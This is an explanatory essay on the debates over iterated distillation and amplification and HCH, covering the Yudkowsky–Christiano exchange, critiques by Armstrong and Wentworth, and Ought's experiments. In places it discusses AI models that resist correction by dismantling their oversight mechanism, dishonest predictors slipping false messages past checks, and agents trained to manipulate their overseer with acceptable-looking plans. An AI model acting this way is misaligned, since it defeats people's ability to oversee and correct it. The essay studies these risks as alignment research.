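Yudkowsky most liked the proposal's idea of imitating humans exactly. He contrasted it with training a system to pass a test of its results. If you ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, you can easily check that it solves the cube, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because it is easy to test for X and hard to test that the program wasn't optimised for anything else. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person avoids the problem because it has only the properties that the person has.

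He then argued that exact imitation is too strict a requirement. It is harder to build a Go program that a scholar would mistake for the historical master Shuusaku than to build one that beats him. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any human, and its builders would have a dangerous superintelligence before they could start making one safe.

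A weaker AI might be enough to produce a less exact imitation, but the imitation's safety would depend on how it differed from the person. Yudkowsky would trust an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, but not one that had merely convinced a human judge it was human, since it could have any fault the judge couldn't detect.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but thought it implausible and said that his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped to solve the problem with informed oversight and techniques for worst-case performance. In informed oversight, a smarter agent examines a weaker one and has enough access to its thinking to tell whether an action has a harmful purpose. Techniques for worst-case performance are meant to find situations in which an agent would behave badly, or to prove that it never would. Christiano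 wanted even a poor imitation to be safe. It might "mess up all over the place", but it would not be pursuing a harmful goal. He said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either informed oversight or reliable worst-case performance was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Much of Yudkowsky's remaining argument concerned an idea for getting honest predictions from untrusted AIs. Researchers would train a million predictors, compare their predictions with what real people did, and discard the dishonest ones. But a dishonest predictor might look almost as accurate as an honest one if it assigned just one-millionth of its probability to false messages. After a million samples, its odds relative to an honest predictor would fall by a factor of only about 2.7. Yudkowsky estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about 7 million samples,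 or 14 million after allowing for lucky guesses among a million predictors. If each sample is one person thinking for a day, 14 million samples would take about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce the number of samples needed to a small, fixed number for each bad predictor. More importantly, he had offered the idea as one of three possible techniques when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could train a reliable system, and had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought even a tenfold one almost certainly would be.

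| Yudkowsky's objection | Does it assume exact imitation? | What it concerns | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parts can make an unaligned whole | No | HCH, and IDA with decomposition | True, but his argument doesn't assume otherwise |
| People with one day each can't invent Hessian-free optimisation | No | Factored cognition | He disagreed and proposed experiments |
| Running a system for longer may stop helping | No | Any kind of amplification | True, but humans are probably good enough |
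| Exact imitation requires a superintelligence | Yes | IDA with exact imitation | True, so he relies on other methods |
| Sorting a million predictors costs too much | It assumes faithful imitation | One technique for reliable training | He no longer favoured the technique |
| An inexact imitation may hide harmful behaviour | No | Distillation | Oversight and worst-case techniques must prevent it |

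Yudkowsky concluded that the approach could not produce an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence) for anyone who didn't already have an aligned superintelligence. This follows most directly from his argument about exact imitation, which Christiano rejected as a description of his plan. But without exact imitation, the plan depends on informed oversight and worst-case techniques, neither of which anyone had shown to work. Yudkowsky had raised this problem when he suggested that relaxing the imitation might bring back all the usual dangers.

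Christiano accepted the difficulties "to a large extent", though not Yudkowsky's account of his current beliefs. He thought most of these difficulties would also affect other approaches to alignment, including MIRI's more theoretical research. He had, however, mostly agreed with how another critic characterised his position in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, and had also accepted that any alignment scheme would need a better understanding of deliberation. Yudkowsky remained excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use.

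Yudkowsky's later objections, in the comments under Zhu's FAQ, were mostly about training. He argued that a search powerful enough to find humanlike thinking might no longer be neutral, so nobody could assume it would simply produce what the training examples specified. He also suspected that corrigibility would be very hard to learn from examples, because deferring to others is not a natural way for an intelligence to think.

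Christiano answered that training is just a search for a model that scores well on a test, and that researchers can retrain a model when its circumstances change. He considered it harder to prevent rare failures in which the model dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. These objections apply to distillation whether the model learns from imitation or ratings, but not to HCH, which has no training. Christiano thought one of Yudkowsky's arguments in the thread responded to something he had not proposed. Yudkowsky had argued there that anyone who could check each step of an AI's thinking for alignment would already have solved the whole problem.

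### The objections Christiano paid for

In *Prize for probable problems*, also from March 2018, Christiano himself offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed the obstacles he already thought might be fatal. Important parts of human thinking might be both too big to learn safely and impossible to decompose safely. Amplification might magnify certain errors, corrigibility might be incoherent or hard to learn, and informed oversight or worst-case guarantees might be impossible. Nothing on the list concerned the difficulty of imitating a human exactly, which supports what he told Yudkowsky.

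Half the money went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai understood Christiano's approach to depend on people having a notion of corrigibility that survives amplification. Corrigibility here means, roughly, being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. Dai questioned whether a system could learn this notion in small pieces, so his objection concerns versions of IDA that divide work into small tasks. He later added a note that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano, but Christiano still gave him the largest award.

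Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution, a scheme in which no agent reads the whole question. This is supposed to protect each agent from corrupting messages. But Langlois argued that any such system useful enough to answer general questions could probably carry out any computation. A malicious input might then make the system as a whole run an attacker's program, even if no single agent saw anything harmful. William Saunders added that agents who see only fragments may also be less likely to notice the attack. Zhu had counted the ability to carry out any computation as an advantage of strong HCH, but here it is a weakness. The objection doesn't apply to a version of IDA whose agents read whole questions.

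Langlois made a second argument, which did not win a prize. He reasoned that if the final agent is aligned with the human, every earlier agent must already contain the human's values, so researchers could train a powerful agent on those values directly. A commenter replied that the first agent can't possibly learn all those values. It is supposed to learn corrigibility, and later agents use their greater abilities to work out what a user wants. Langlois answered that his argument would then apply to corrigibility. In another reply, a commenter agreed that researchers could skip amplification if they knew how to train a powerful corrigible agent without a more powerful one to supervise the training.

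Another critic, lucarade, conceded even more to Christiano in *Issues with Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The post grants that IDA is feasible, that the human overseer causes no problems, and that researchers have solved the remaining open problems, but argues that the resulting agent would still not be corrigible. The critique is clearly aimed at IDA, and the disagreement is about whether corrigibility can do what Christiano hoped.

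It was not always clear which argument for IDA's safety the critics were supposed to address. A commenter on Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* said they had gone back and forth between several. IDA might be safe because it starts from human imitation or approval and amplification adds nothing harmful, because a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible, or because researchers will invent worst-case techniques. Yudkowsky had mostly attacked a version of the first, and Christiano had answered with the last.

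### Armstrong on preserving alignment

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, based his 2018 critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, mainly on Cotra's post. He used the same formula as Cotra, kept H in every round and named amplification and distillation separately, so he was clearly writing about IDA. His post never mentions HCH, but one reader, who had worked with Ought for several months, welcomed it as basically the first serious critique of HCH.

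Armstrong's main objection was to the idea of "preserving alignment". An AI may be safe only because it can't do much harm. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends messages. Armstrong accepted that researchers could probably make each new agent safe on its predecessor's tasks, if it chose among the same policies. But the new agent will also have new tasks and more policies to choose from, and its predecessor's good behaviour is little evidence that it will be safe with those.

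Christiano replied that he meant something stronger by "aligned", according to Armstrong's September 2018 account of their disagreement. In Christiano's sense, an aligned agent must avoid unaligned actions and also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same for the next agent. Armstrong agreed that alignment in this sense could carry over from one round to the next, but found the definition much less intuitive. He suspected that any definition that worked would either already contain a full account of human values or be too narrow to make a powerful AI safe.

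Two commenters showed how small failures could add up. One pointed out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of losing alignment in each round becomes serious over many rounds. Smaller steps make each new agent easier to judge but require more rounds. The other commenter imagined an AI that nobody has taught to save energy and that uses ten times as much power after each round. If it starts at one watt, it needs 10 gigawatts after ten rounds, though nothing looks wrong for most of that time.

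More recently, a forum writer made a similar argument without amplification, proposing that each generation of AI models monitor a slightly smarter one. The writer offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as evidence that the first model in the chain could be aligned. This plan isn't IDA, because it doesn't require decomposing tasks or building a stronger composite, but Armstrong's objection applies to it directly, since a model's good behaviour at its present level of power doesn't show that it can judge a successor with more options.

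Armstrong also objects that an agent given only part of a task may lack the context to judge trade-offs. An agent driving someone to a meeting, for example, needs to know whether it may run over a pigeon, and the answer could depend on whether the pigeon is the last of its species. Giving every agent the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, and writing down every trade-off in advance would be as hard as the original alignment problem. This is an objection to factored cognition as a way of keeping agents aligned. It would also apply to HCH, but not to a version of IDA that gives each helper the whole task.

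Armstrong also compared H to a king who depends on ministers for summaries and predictions. The ministers can steer the king without lying, by choosing what to emphasise, and a bias they all share would be enough. Training could make this worse. If H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first one that looks acceptable, the next model learns to produce acceptable-looking plans quickly. Armstrong thought that a few more rounds could produce agents extremely skilled at manipulating H. This argument depends on distillation, because without training the copies would never learn which plans H accepts, yet Armstrong had said at the start that he had no real objection to distillation.

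Armstrong thought IDA would also have to resolve people's contradictory preferences into a single goal. Dai replied that Cotra's post had left out corrigibility, which is central to how Christiano intends the scheme to work. A corrigible agent doesn't need a complete account of the user's values. Christiano saw many possible problems with his use of corrigibility but did not immediately see why inconsistent preferences would be one of them, and suspected a miscommunication. This part of Armstrong's critique therefore depends on an omission in the summary he read, but his points about new powers and manipulative summaries do not, since a corrigible agent also has to stay corrigible when it becomes more powerful.

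### Many fixed points and ten levels

The objection that HCH has many solutions was aimed at HCH and called it by that name. In the notation for IDA, HCH is any X for which X = Amplify(H, X). This definition doesn't rule out an answer that brainwashes people into repeating it, which cousin_it had imagined in a comment under paulfchristiano's post. It also doesn't rule out a tree of people who are irrationally convinced that God exists and believe that nobody can communicate the proof.

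The number of solutions depends on what Hugh does. If he always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the answer he gets, every possible X satisfies the equation. If he adds up a list of numbers by splitting it until each piece contains only two, and adds those himself, there is only one solution for that task, because the questions shrink, as they do in Vaniver's example of the lemmas.

Cousin_it had also asked whether an approximation of HCH would reach the right solution. IDA builds each model from the one before, so it doesn't choose among the solutions. For example, the equation x = x² has two solutions, 0 and 1, but repeatedly squaring one half gives a quarter, then a sixteenth, and approaches 0. Similarly, if Hugh always passes questions on and A[0] always answers "I don't know", every later model will give the same answer, which is useless but isn't brainwashing. A tree with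 a fixed number of levels has no ambiguity either, since the people at the bottom have no machine to consult.

So the objection, in its original form, doesn't apply to a scheme trained from the bottom up. But a brainwashing answer could still enter during training, for example when a model searches for answers that people rate highly. If Hugh then repeats the answer, the next model learns it, and further rounds preserve it. Christiano conceded that anyone who relies on HCH must rule out bad solutions. In IDA, the corresponding task is to stop such an answer from appearing in any round, which is one of the problems he had listed when he announced the prize.

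Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, wondered what the machine was for, since it seemed to give the same answer Hugh would reach alone, only faster. That may be true if Hugh has unlimited time, but in the interesting cases his time is limited. Harth noted that whether any human could make the tree superintelligent with an hour per copy depends on a version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

Christiano's guess that ten levels of people, with ten questions and one day each, might get from no calculus to general relativity depends on the same hypothesis. Cousin_it was unsure how optimistic to be, since one day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. He asked Christiano to explain his reasoning and describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. His comment was the most upvoted in the discussion, but nobody answered it.

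Cousin_it's doubt is almost the same as Yudkowsky's about Hessian-free optimisation, and both concern factored cognition. The definition of HCH doesn't limit people to one day. In Yudkowsky's account, the limit came from training, which needs many examples of complete human work. If a future version of IDA could learn from fewer, longer examples, this objection would weaken, although HCH would stay the same.

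### Wentworth's argument against dividing problems

In 2022 John Wentworth took the doubt about decomposition further in a critique of problem factorisation, which is essentially the factored cognition hypothesis. He called the critique a rant, meant to convey his intuitions, and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He traced a family of proposals back to the infinite bureaucracy of HCH, and compared debate to an extremely long jury trial.

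Wentworth thought that experience of ordinary companies had already refuted this. Most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still perform badly because coordination and clean boundaries between teams' work are scarce. A commenter gave the example of a ten-person engineering team whose members had to keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have made the project collapse.

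Wentworth also cited an Ought experiment in which people worked on programming problems in relay. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* classifies a relay as iteration, in which each person receives the problem and the previous person's partial answer. In recursion, each person can ask more people for help, and HCH is the limiting case, with no bound on the number of calls. The relay is therefore better evidence about iteration than about recursive schemes such as HCH.

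Wentworth's remaining evidence came from "sandwiching", Cotra's proposal to have a person without expert knowledge work with a more knowledgeable model and try to match an expert. He predicted poor results, since product designers who can't write code have the same difficulty working with engineers. One commenter replied that sandwiching can test any method for supervising a model, not just those based on factorisation, by holding back the expert's answers until the end. If it failed with one method, that would not show that problems can't be divided.

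Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought Wentworth had relied too heavily on human institutions. Economists attribute much of firms' inefficiency to conflicting interests among the people in them, but the copies in HCH have the same interests and can supply unlimited labour for coordination. Wentworth replied that people with a common goal still lack information about one another's costs. A commenter described a house whose residents spent hours each week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, although they trusted one another completely. They saved most of that time by charging each resident a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home.

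Wentworth added that shared goals would not protect a large tree from selection among ideas. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling, each copy above passes it up, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top. Christiano had already listed this kind of selection among his unsolved problems. This selection is a strong objection to HCH, and it also affects IDA if the human and the helpers pass such messages on during training.

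Shah's reply shows that he and Wentworth had different systems in mind. Wentworth expected the units to have human weaknesses, because "the original point of HCH" was to go beyond one person's abilities while still training on human imitation. But HCH involves no training, so this describes the imitation version of IDA. Shah was imagining a model trained by imitation or ratings to do a task at about human level, without a person's other desires. He thought producing such a model was the hard part, and a separate problem from bureaucracy.

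Shah also pointed out that researchers would only have to teach one model how to coordinate and could then use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should say so in their proposals and test it on people. Shah's other argument was that 100 rounds of IDA would approximate a bureaucracy far larger than any real one. Wentworth answered that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

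Another commenter argued against thinking of the highest levels of the tree as ordinary people, because IDA retrains its agents after every round. One round could leave the important problems unsolved as long as the next did better. On this view, Wentworth's criticism of an infinite tree of humans leaves open whether IDA can work. Each amplification only has to make the system somewhat more capable, and Wentworth expected a small team of his own copies to do much better than he could alone. But IDA will stop improving if larger teams do no better than smaller ones.

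Another reply noted that nearly all start-ups sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth accepted that some problems can be divided, and mentioned production lines and competitive markets. But he claimed that an alignment strategy built on factorisation has to divide every subproblem it meets, so a single one that people can't divide might make it fail. This is a fair objection to the factored cognition hypothesis, which covers arbitrary tasks, but it is too strong for a version of IDA that only needs people to divide up the evaluation of a proposed action. Cotra had defended that narrower assumption to him a year earlier.

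Christiano's response is recorded only in Wentworth's account of a 2019 conversation. Wentworth asked what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano basically said he would return to more foundational research. Wentworth credited him with having done so by 2022.

Wentworth also said in the comments that he had mostly not been talking about versions of HCH that resemble a society, with small teams, public forums and rewards for solving problems. He thought copies of himself would do fine in such a society, and he would be much more optimistic still if they could run experiments. Another commenter thought strong HCH could support one if everyone in it passed pointers reliably, but added that nobody could count on that.

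## Experiments with people: what they tested

Christiano wanted experiments to settle his dispute with Yudkowsky about decomposition, and Ought ran the ones that came closest to doing so. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought had groups of people work on small pieces of larger tasks, with no trained models taking part.

### Questions split into a tree

Ought (2018) reported in July that it had tested Mosaic, its app for breaking down questions, only informally and with one user at a time. Someone who breaks down a question alone remembers all of it while working on each part, so these trials couldn't show what information is lost when different people work on the parts. Ought planned to test this with about five people.

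By December 2018, Ought had run seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, a participant opens a workspace with one question, then either answers it or creates subquestions for others. The questions in all but one session came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace, except in the last session.

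The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought had no comparison group, but estimated that one person would need 5 to 10 minutes for a question that took a group at least one to two hours, so an hour was too short for most questions. Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted that the sessions had reached the core difficulty of the problem. It said it had not designed the sessions to provide substantial evidence either way.

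The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussion of strategy, whereas the copies in Ought's original thought experiment work for about 2,500 hours.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought began to favour limits on how much each person could read and write, such as 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that a group could obviously have decomposed. Oracles save a lot of time, but a group that succeeds with them has only shown that it can do the work the oracles didn't do.

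Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, checked what small steps can achieve in principle. He used a question-answering program to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The program stored his steps and could then evaluate any other expression without him. Small steps are therefore enough for anything a computer can do, but someone still has to find the right steps for a problem that nobody knows how to program.

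### A problem passed along a line

Ought's relay experiment ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and then a new player took over. Ought counted 98 people, who took 281 turns on 40 puzzles over about 47 hours. They solved four of the puzzles. Ought later reported slightly higher totals of 103 people and 48 hours.

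In the relay, players worked on each puzzle one after another. In the example of the eight numbers, a player would add 5 and 2, cross them out, write 7 and leave. The next player would see the 7 and the remaining six numbers. Players did not ask helpers questions and wait for answers, as people do in HCH, and they could not work on separate halves of the list at the same time. They could see the whole puzzle and all the earlier notes, so only the ten minutes they had for reading limited how much of the context they could take in.

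The relays solved four of the 40 puzzles, but most puzzles got little work. The average was seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 puzzles had at most four turns. Ought expected a player working alone, with no notes to read, to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. It did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient.

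In the relay's longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. A step like that is effectively a subquestion, so the relay worked best for this player when it most resembled a tree of subquestions.

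### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers, which it called factored generation, to asking them to choose between answers that experts had produced, which it called factored evaluation. Ought regarded both as factored cognition, but Shah had listed factored cognition and factored evaluation as separate hypotheses. A report that "factored cognition" failed can therefore refer to either kind of work, depending on whose terms the writer uses.

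Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question, their ability doesn't need to be rebuilt from small pieces. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Answering any interesting question had turned out to need extremely large trees. The last reason was the same as Christiano's objection to mimicry, which applies whenever a learner can't copy a demonstration exactly.

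In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album without reading the review. Two experts had read it, and one was trying to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge, under the same limits, decided which answer to believe. That judge could ask questions too, and so on until a judge chose an answer without asking any. Experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

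By October 2019, more than 60 people were taking part, but Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. One tree ran for over two months without reaching a decision, although 22 people had worked on its 42 subquestions. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path to explore, which brought the game closer to debate. It had also expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but participants mostly found tricks that suited music reviews and these particular rules. Ought decided its own staff would have to devise the strategies.

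### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler version. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. In either case, they argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated the probability that its claim was true. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

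As a baseline, judges who saw a claim with no evidence guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. Ought's analysis of the full arguments covers 49 claims, of which 24 were true. With the cut-offs Ought found to be best for each condition, judges were 55 per cent accurate with no evidence, 65 per cent accurate with quotations for the claim itself, and 69 per cent accurate with the larger trees, which averaged about four steps.

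These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Tuning the cut-offs brought even the judges without evidence to 55 per cent. Other cut-offs for the larger trees gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent. At the best setting, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. Ought wanted this kind of caution, but the procedure also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

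A rule that rejects an argument for one weak-looking step will reject many good arguments. If judges recognise each sound step 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 per cent of the time. Relaxing the rule would have let more bad arguments pass, because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average rating for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false.

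Some mistakes arose because judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim, but meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate. Ought found several cases in which a false claim was more than 60 per cent likely given only a quotation, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review. A full review could run to 5,000 characters, and the second expert often couldn't find 200 that cleared up the misunderstanding.

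Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some good arguments from bad ones but was "brittle", even with so few steps. It couldn't tell whether the larger trees did better than the single-step arguments, and the judges of the larger trees had sometimes seen more text. Ought's employees had written the claims, knew the purpose of the study and picked claims that suited small trees. The experts had also divided up each argument in advance, after reading the review. The study therefore tested whether people can check a decomposition but not whether they can find one.

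| Experiment | People | Limit on each person | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, 2018 | 7 to 10 in each of seven sessions | Usually 90 seconds per workspace | None; an estimate of 5 to 10 minutes for one person | A few questions solved |
| Relay, 2018 | About 100 | 10 minutes per turn | None; an estimate of 20 to 90 minutes for one person | 4 of 40 puzzles solved |
| Judging two experts, 2019 | More than 60 | 650 characters and six questions | None | Not yet reliable |
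| Judging arguments, 2020 | Not given; 2,722 judgments | About 400 to 600 characters per step | Judges with no evidence | 69 per cent accuracy, against 55 per cent |

### What failure and success can show

Of the five questions from the start, only the one about decomposition has different answers across the four experiments. In all four, people did the work and nobody trained a model on it, so there was no training signal and no repeated cycle of training. Mosaic's users and the 2019 judges split questions themselves, experts split the arguments in 2020, and relay players could choose whether to split a puzzle. Three of the experiments were therefore small cases of factored cognition, and the relay was only partly one. The judges rated claims much as an overseer rates actions, but no approval-directed agent learned from their ratings.

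Suppose the Mosaic groups had kept failing at SAT questions after a year of practice. That would be good evidence against factored cognition with ten people and 90 seconds each, and weaker evidence against versions with more people or more time. It would not be evidence about distillation. If seven people in a room can't add eight numbers correctly, they can't supply correct totals to train A[3] on, but watching them doesn't show whether a network would learn to add from correct totals.

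The slowness of the groups is also weak evidence against IDA. A group that takes twelve times as long as one person is impractical on its own, but distillation is meant to remove that delay. In a forum discussion about whether people could solve a textbook's hardest exercise this way, one commenter accepted that IDA might work even if no human experiment of this kind succeeded. The commenter thought Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than looking for tasks where failure would rule out factored cognition.

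Even if the experiments had succeeded completely, most of that case would still have needed to be made. Experiments with people mainly test one of Cotra's three conditions, that humans can keep amplifying themselves. The 2019 experiments with malicious experts added a limited test of whether a group stays honest when some members are dishonest. Neither kind of experiment can test whether distillation preserves alignment, because that depends on how a trained network handles inputs that weren't in its training data.

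### How readers used the results

Ought presented its work as a possible source of training data for IDA. Owain Evans, who worked on the argument study, announced it to alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). He described its goal more broadly, as learning about the viability of IDA, debate and related approaches. He also made clear that the experiments involved no machine learning, so a careful reader would not have taken them for a trial of IDA.

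Wei Dai replied to Evans that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about and what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Factored cognition was the right idea to ask about, but nobody answered him there. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a paper calling for more research with human participants, makes a narrower claim, citing Ought's project only as earlier work that combined AI safety with social science.

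The discussion under the relay report, which described programmers taking ten-minute turns at maths puzzles, moved further from the experiment itself. One reader asked whether factored cognition was meant for people or for AIs, vaguely remembering that the point was to switch off a powerful AI before it had time to turn unfriendly. Another replied that the hypothesis concerns how capable the combined system would be, not whether it would stay aligned. Other readers then debated whether it would be safe to scale up a human, and one of them thought the scheme used an uploaded copy of a person. Another commenter replied that, as they understood it, HCH would use a machine learning system trained to give a person's answers, and that this system would itself run HCH together with a way of approximating it.

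Ben Goldhaber, who led the relay, was more modest in the discussion. Asked what the relay implied for the larger scientific question, he said there wasn't much to conclude, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the poor results. Ought had also warned that the relay would be less relevant if tree-shaped decomposition mattered. So when Wentworth cited the relay in 2022 as evidence against dividing up problems, its organisers had already discounted the result. One commenter on his critique thought people could trade examples for and against decomposition forever, and wanted researchers to agree on how results should change their minds, for instance by registering predictions in advance. Ought had listed the lack of preregistration among the flaws of its argument study.

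Ought's objections were thus mostly warnings it gave with the results, before anyone could overstate them. Christiano gave Ought money, and he and William Saunders suggested a strategy for the 2019 judges. The judges would ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between their answers, then follow it. But Christiano didn't join the discussion under Evans's announcement.

### The case for a broader reading

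These results can still reasonably be taken as evidence about the versions of IDA that rely on decomposition. If people can't divide up a task well, those versions have no good answers to distil, however well distillation works. The tasks were also easy, since one person could answer an SAT question in minutes, whereas IDA would eventually have to handle questions that no person could answer alone. Ought also treated its experience as evidence when it gave up factored generation because the trees were too large.

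More people and more practice would fix some of what went wrong. SAT questions needed longer sessions, and the relay needed players who stayed with one puzzle. The problem with the film reviews looks harder to fix, because the evidence against a false claim was sometimes spread over the whole text. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but it hadn't tried either. A model that reads 400 characters at a time would face the same difficulty as the judges, and its successor would learn its mistakes. This is a warning about versions of IDA that divide text into small pieces, but not about a version in which each helper reads the whole review and could see that the "kids" were adults.

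## Experiments with trained models: what they tested

Ought's groups divided up tasks but trained no model on the results. The first experiments on iterated amplification did train models, but only on tasks that the researchers already knew how to divide, so they didn't test whether people could work out how to divide a task.

### Five tasks with a program in place of the human

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) trained a model on five toy problems with exact answers. In one, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to find where an item ended up after up to 63 rearrangements. The others involved evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values, finding the distance between two points in a network, and identifying which group a point belonged to.

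A hand-written program played the role of H, the human. To follow an item through 63 rearrangements, the program queried the model for the item's position after 31, queried it again for where an item in that position would be after another 31, and looked up the last move itself. If the model can already handle 31 rearrangements, the program needs only two queries and one lookup instead of 63 lookups. The next version of the model then learns to give the position after 63 rearrangements directly.

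To save the human's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the program would ask and how it would combine the answers, then used this model to generate the training data. The program had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries, depending on the task, whereas a model trained on the true answers needed tens of millions of examples. An expert who could only divide the problems would therefore have had hundreds of times less work than one who supplied the answers. However, training took slightly more steps than it did with the true answers, and about twice as much computation per question.

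The main model learned to predict the composite's answers, which is distillation by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the composite. Their results therefore provide evidence about the version of IDA that Shah considered canonical, but little about the version in Zhu's FAQ, which relies on ratings.

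Errors accumulated slowly. The model was always less accurate than the composite it was imitating. On each new level, the composite was slightly less accurate than the model was on the level below, because the composite needed several correct answers at once. The program could catch some mistakes. If the answers it received were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of a guess.

The distance problem shows that amplification doesn't have to make questions smaller. To find the first step on a route, the program asks the model for that same first step. It gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, checks that both are neighbours of the starting point, and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. In HCH this rule would never finish, because every copy would pass on the question it had received. In training it works because the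 model always gives some answer, even a random one, and the comparisons gradually improve its answers.

The paper contains Christiano's own version of the two claims that Shah and Zhu made about HCH, though it doesn't mention HCH. The first is that, if all goes well, the final agent "approximates" the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The second is that the agent's internal procedure will generally not mirror the decomposition used in training. The second claim was a prediction, because the researchers measured accuracy, which can't show how a network reaches its answers.

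The experiments showed that the training loop can be stable and efficient with no external measure of success, provided that somebody already has a good decomposition. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, so Wentworth could accept every result in the paper without changing his mind about dividing up problems.

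### Summaries of whole books

Three years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used human labellers instead of a program, and books averaging more than 100,000 words instead of toy problems. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a fixed rule cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

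At the lowest level, labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train it by reinforcement learning. At the next level, the labellers worked from the model's summaries of the sections instead of the original text. This is amplification, because the model's help allows a person who hasn't read the book to write or judge a summary of a long stretch of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting such data from people who had to read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example.

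"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", with a fixed decomposition and training that starts from the smallest pieces. It adds that the method could also count as recursive reward modelling, if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help people evaluate the higher ones. Christiano and Leike, the inventors of the two schemes, managed the project together and were content to give the experiment both names.

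The method left out part of distillation. In IDA, each new model learns to do the composite's whole job, but this model learned only the individual steps. In the example with eight numbers, it would be able to add 15 and 21 but would need other copies to supply those subtotals. Wu and colleagues said they had not trained a single model to turn a book into a summary, which would have required a model that could read much more text at once. Their finished system is a tree of copies of one model, so it looks more like a small HCH, with a model in every position, than like the agent IDA is meant to produce.

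The project trained a model repeatedly with amplified human feedback but never distilled the whole task, so accounts differ on whether anyone has tried iterated amplification on a realistic task. Models that can read an entire novel have since become common, which has mostly removed the technical obstacle to distilling the whole task.

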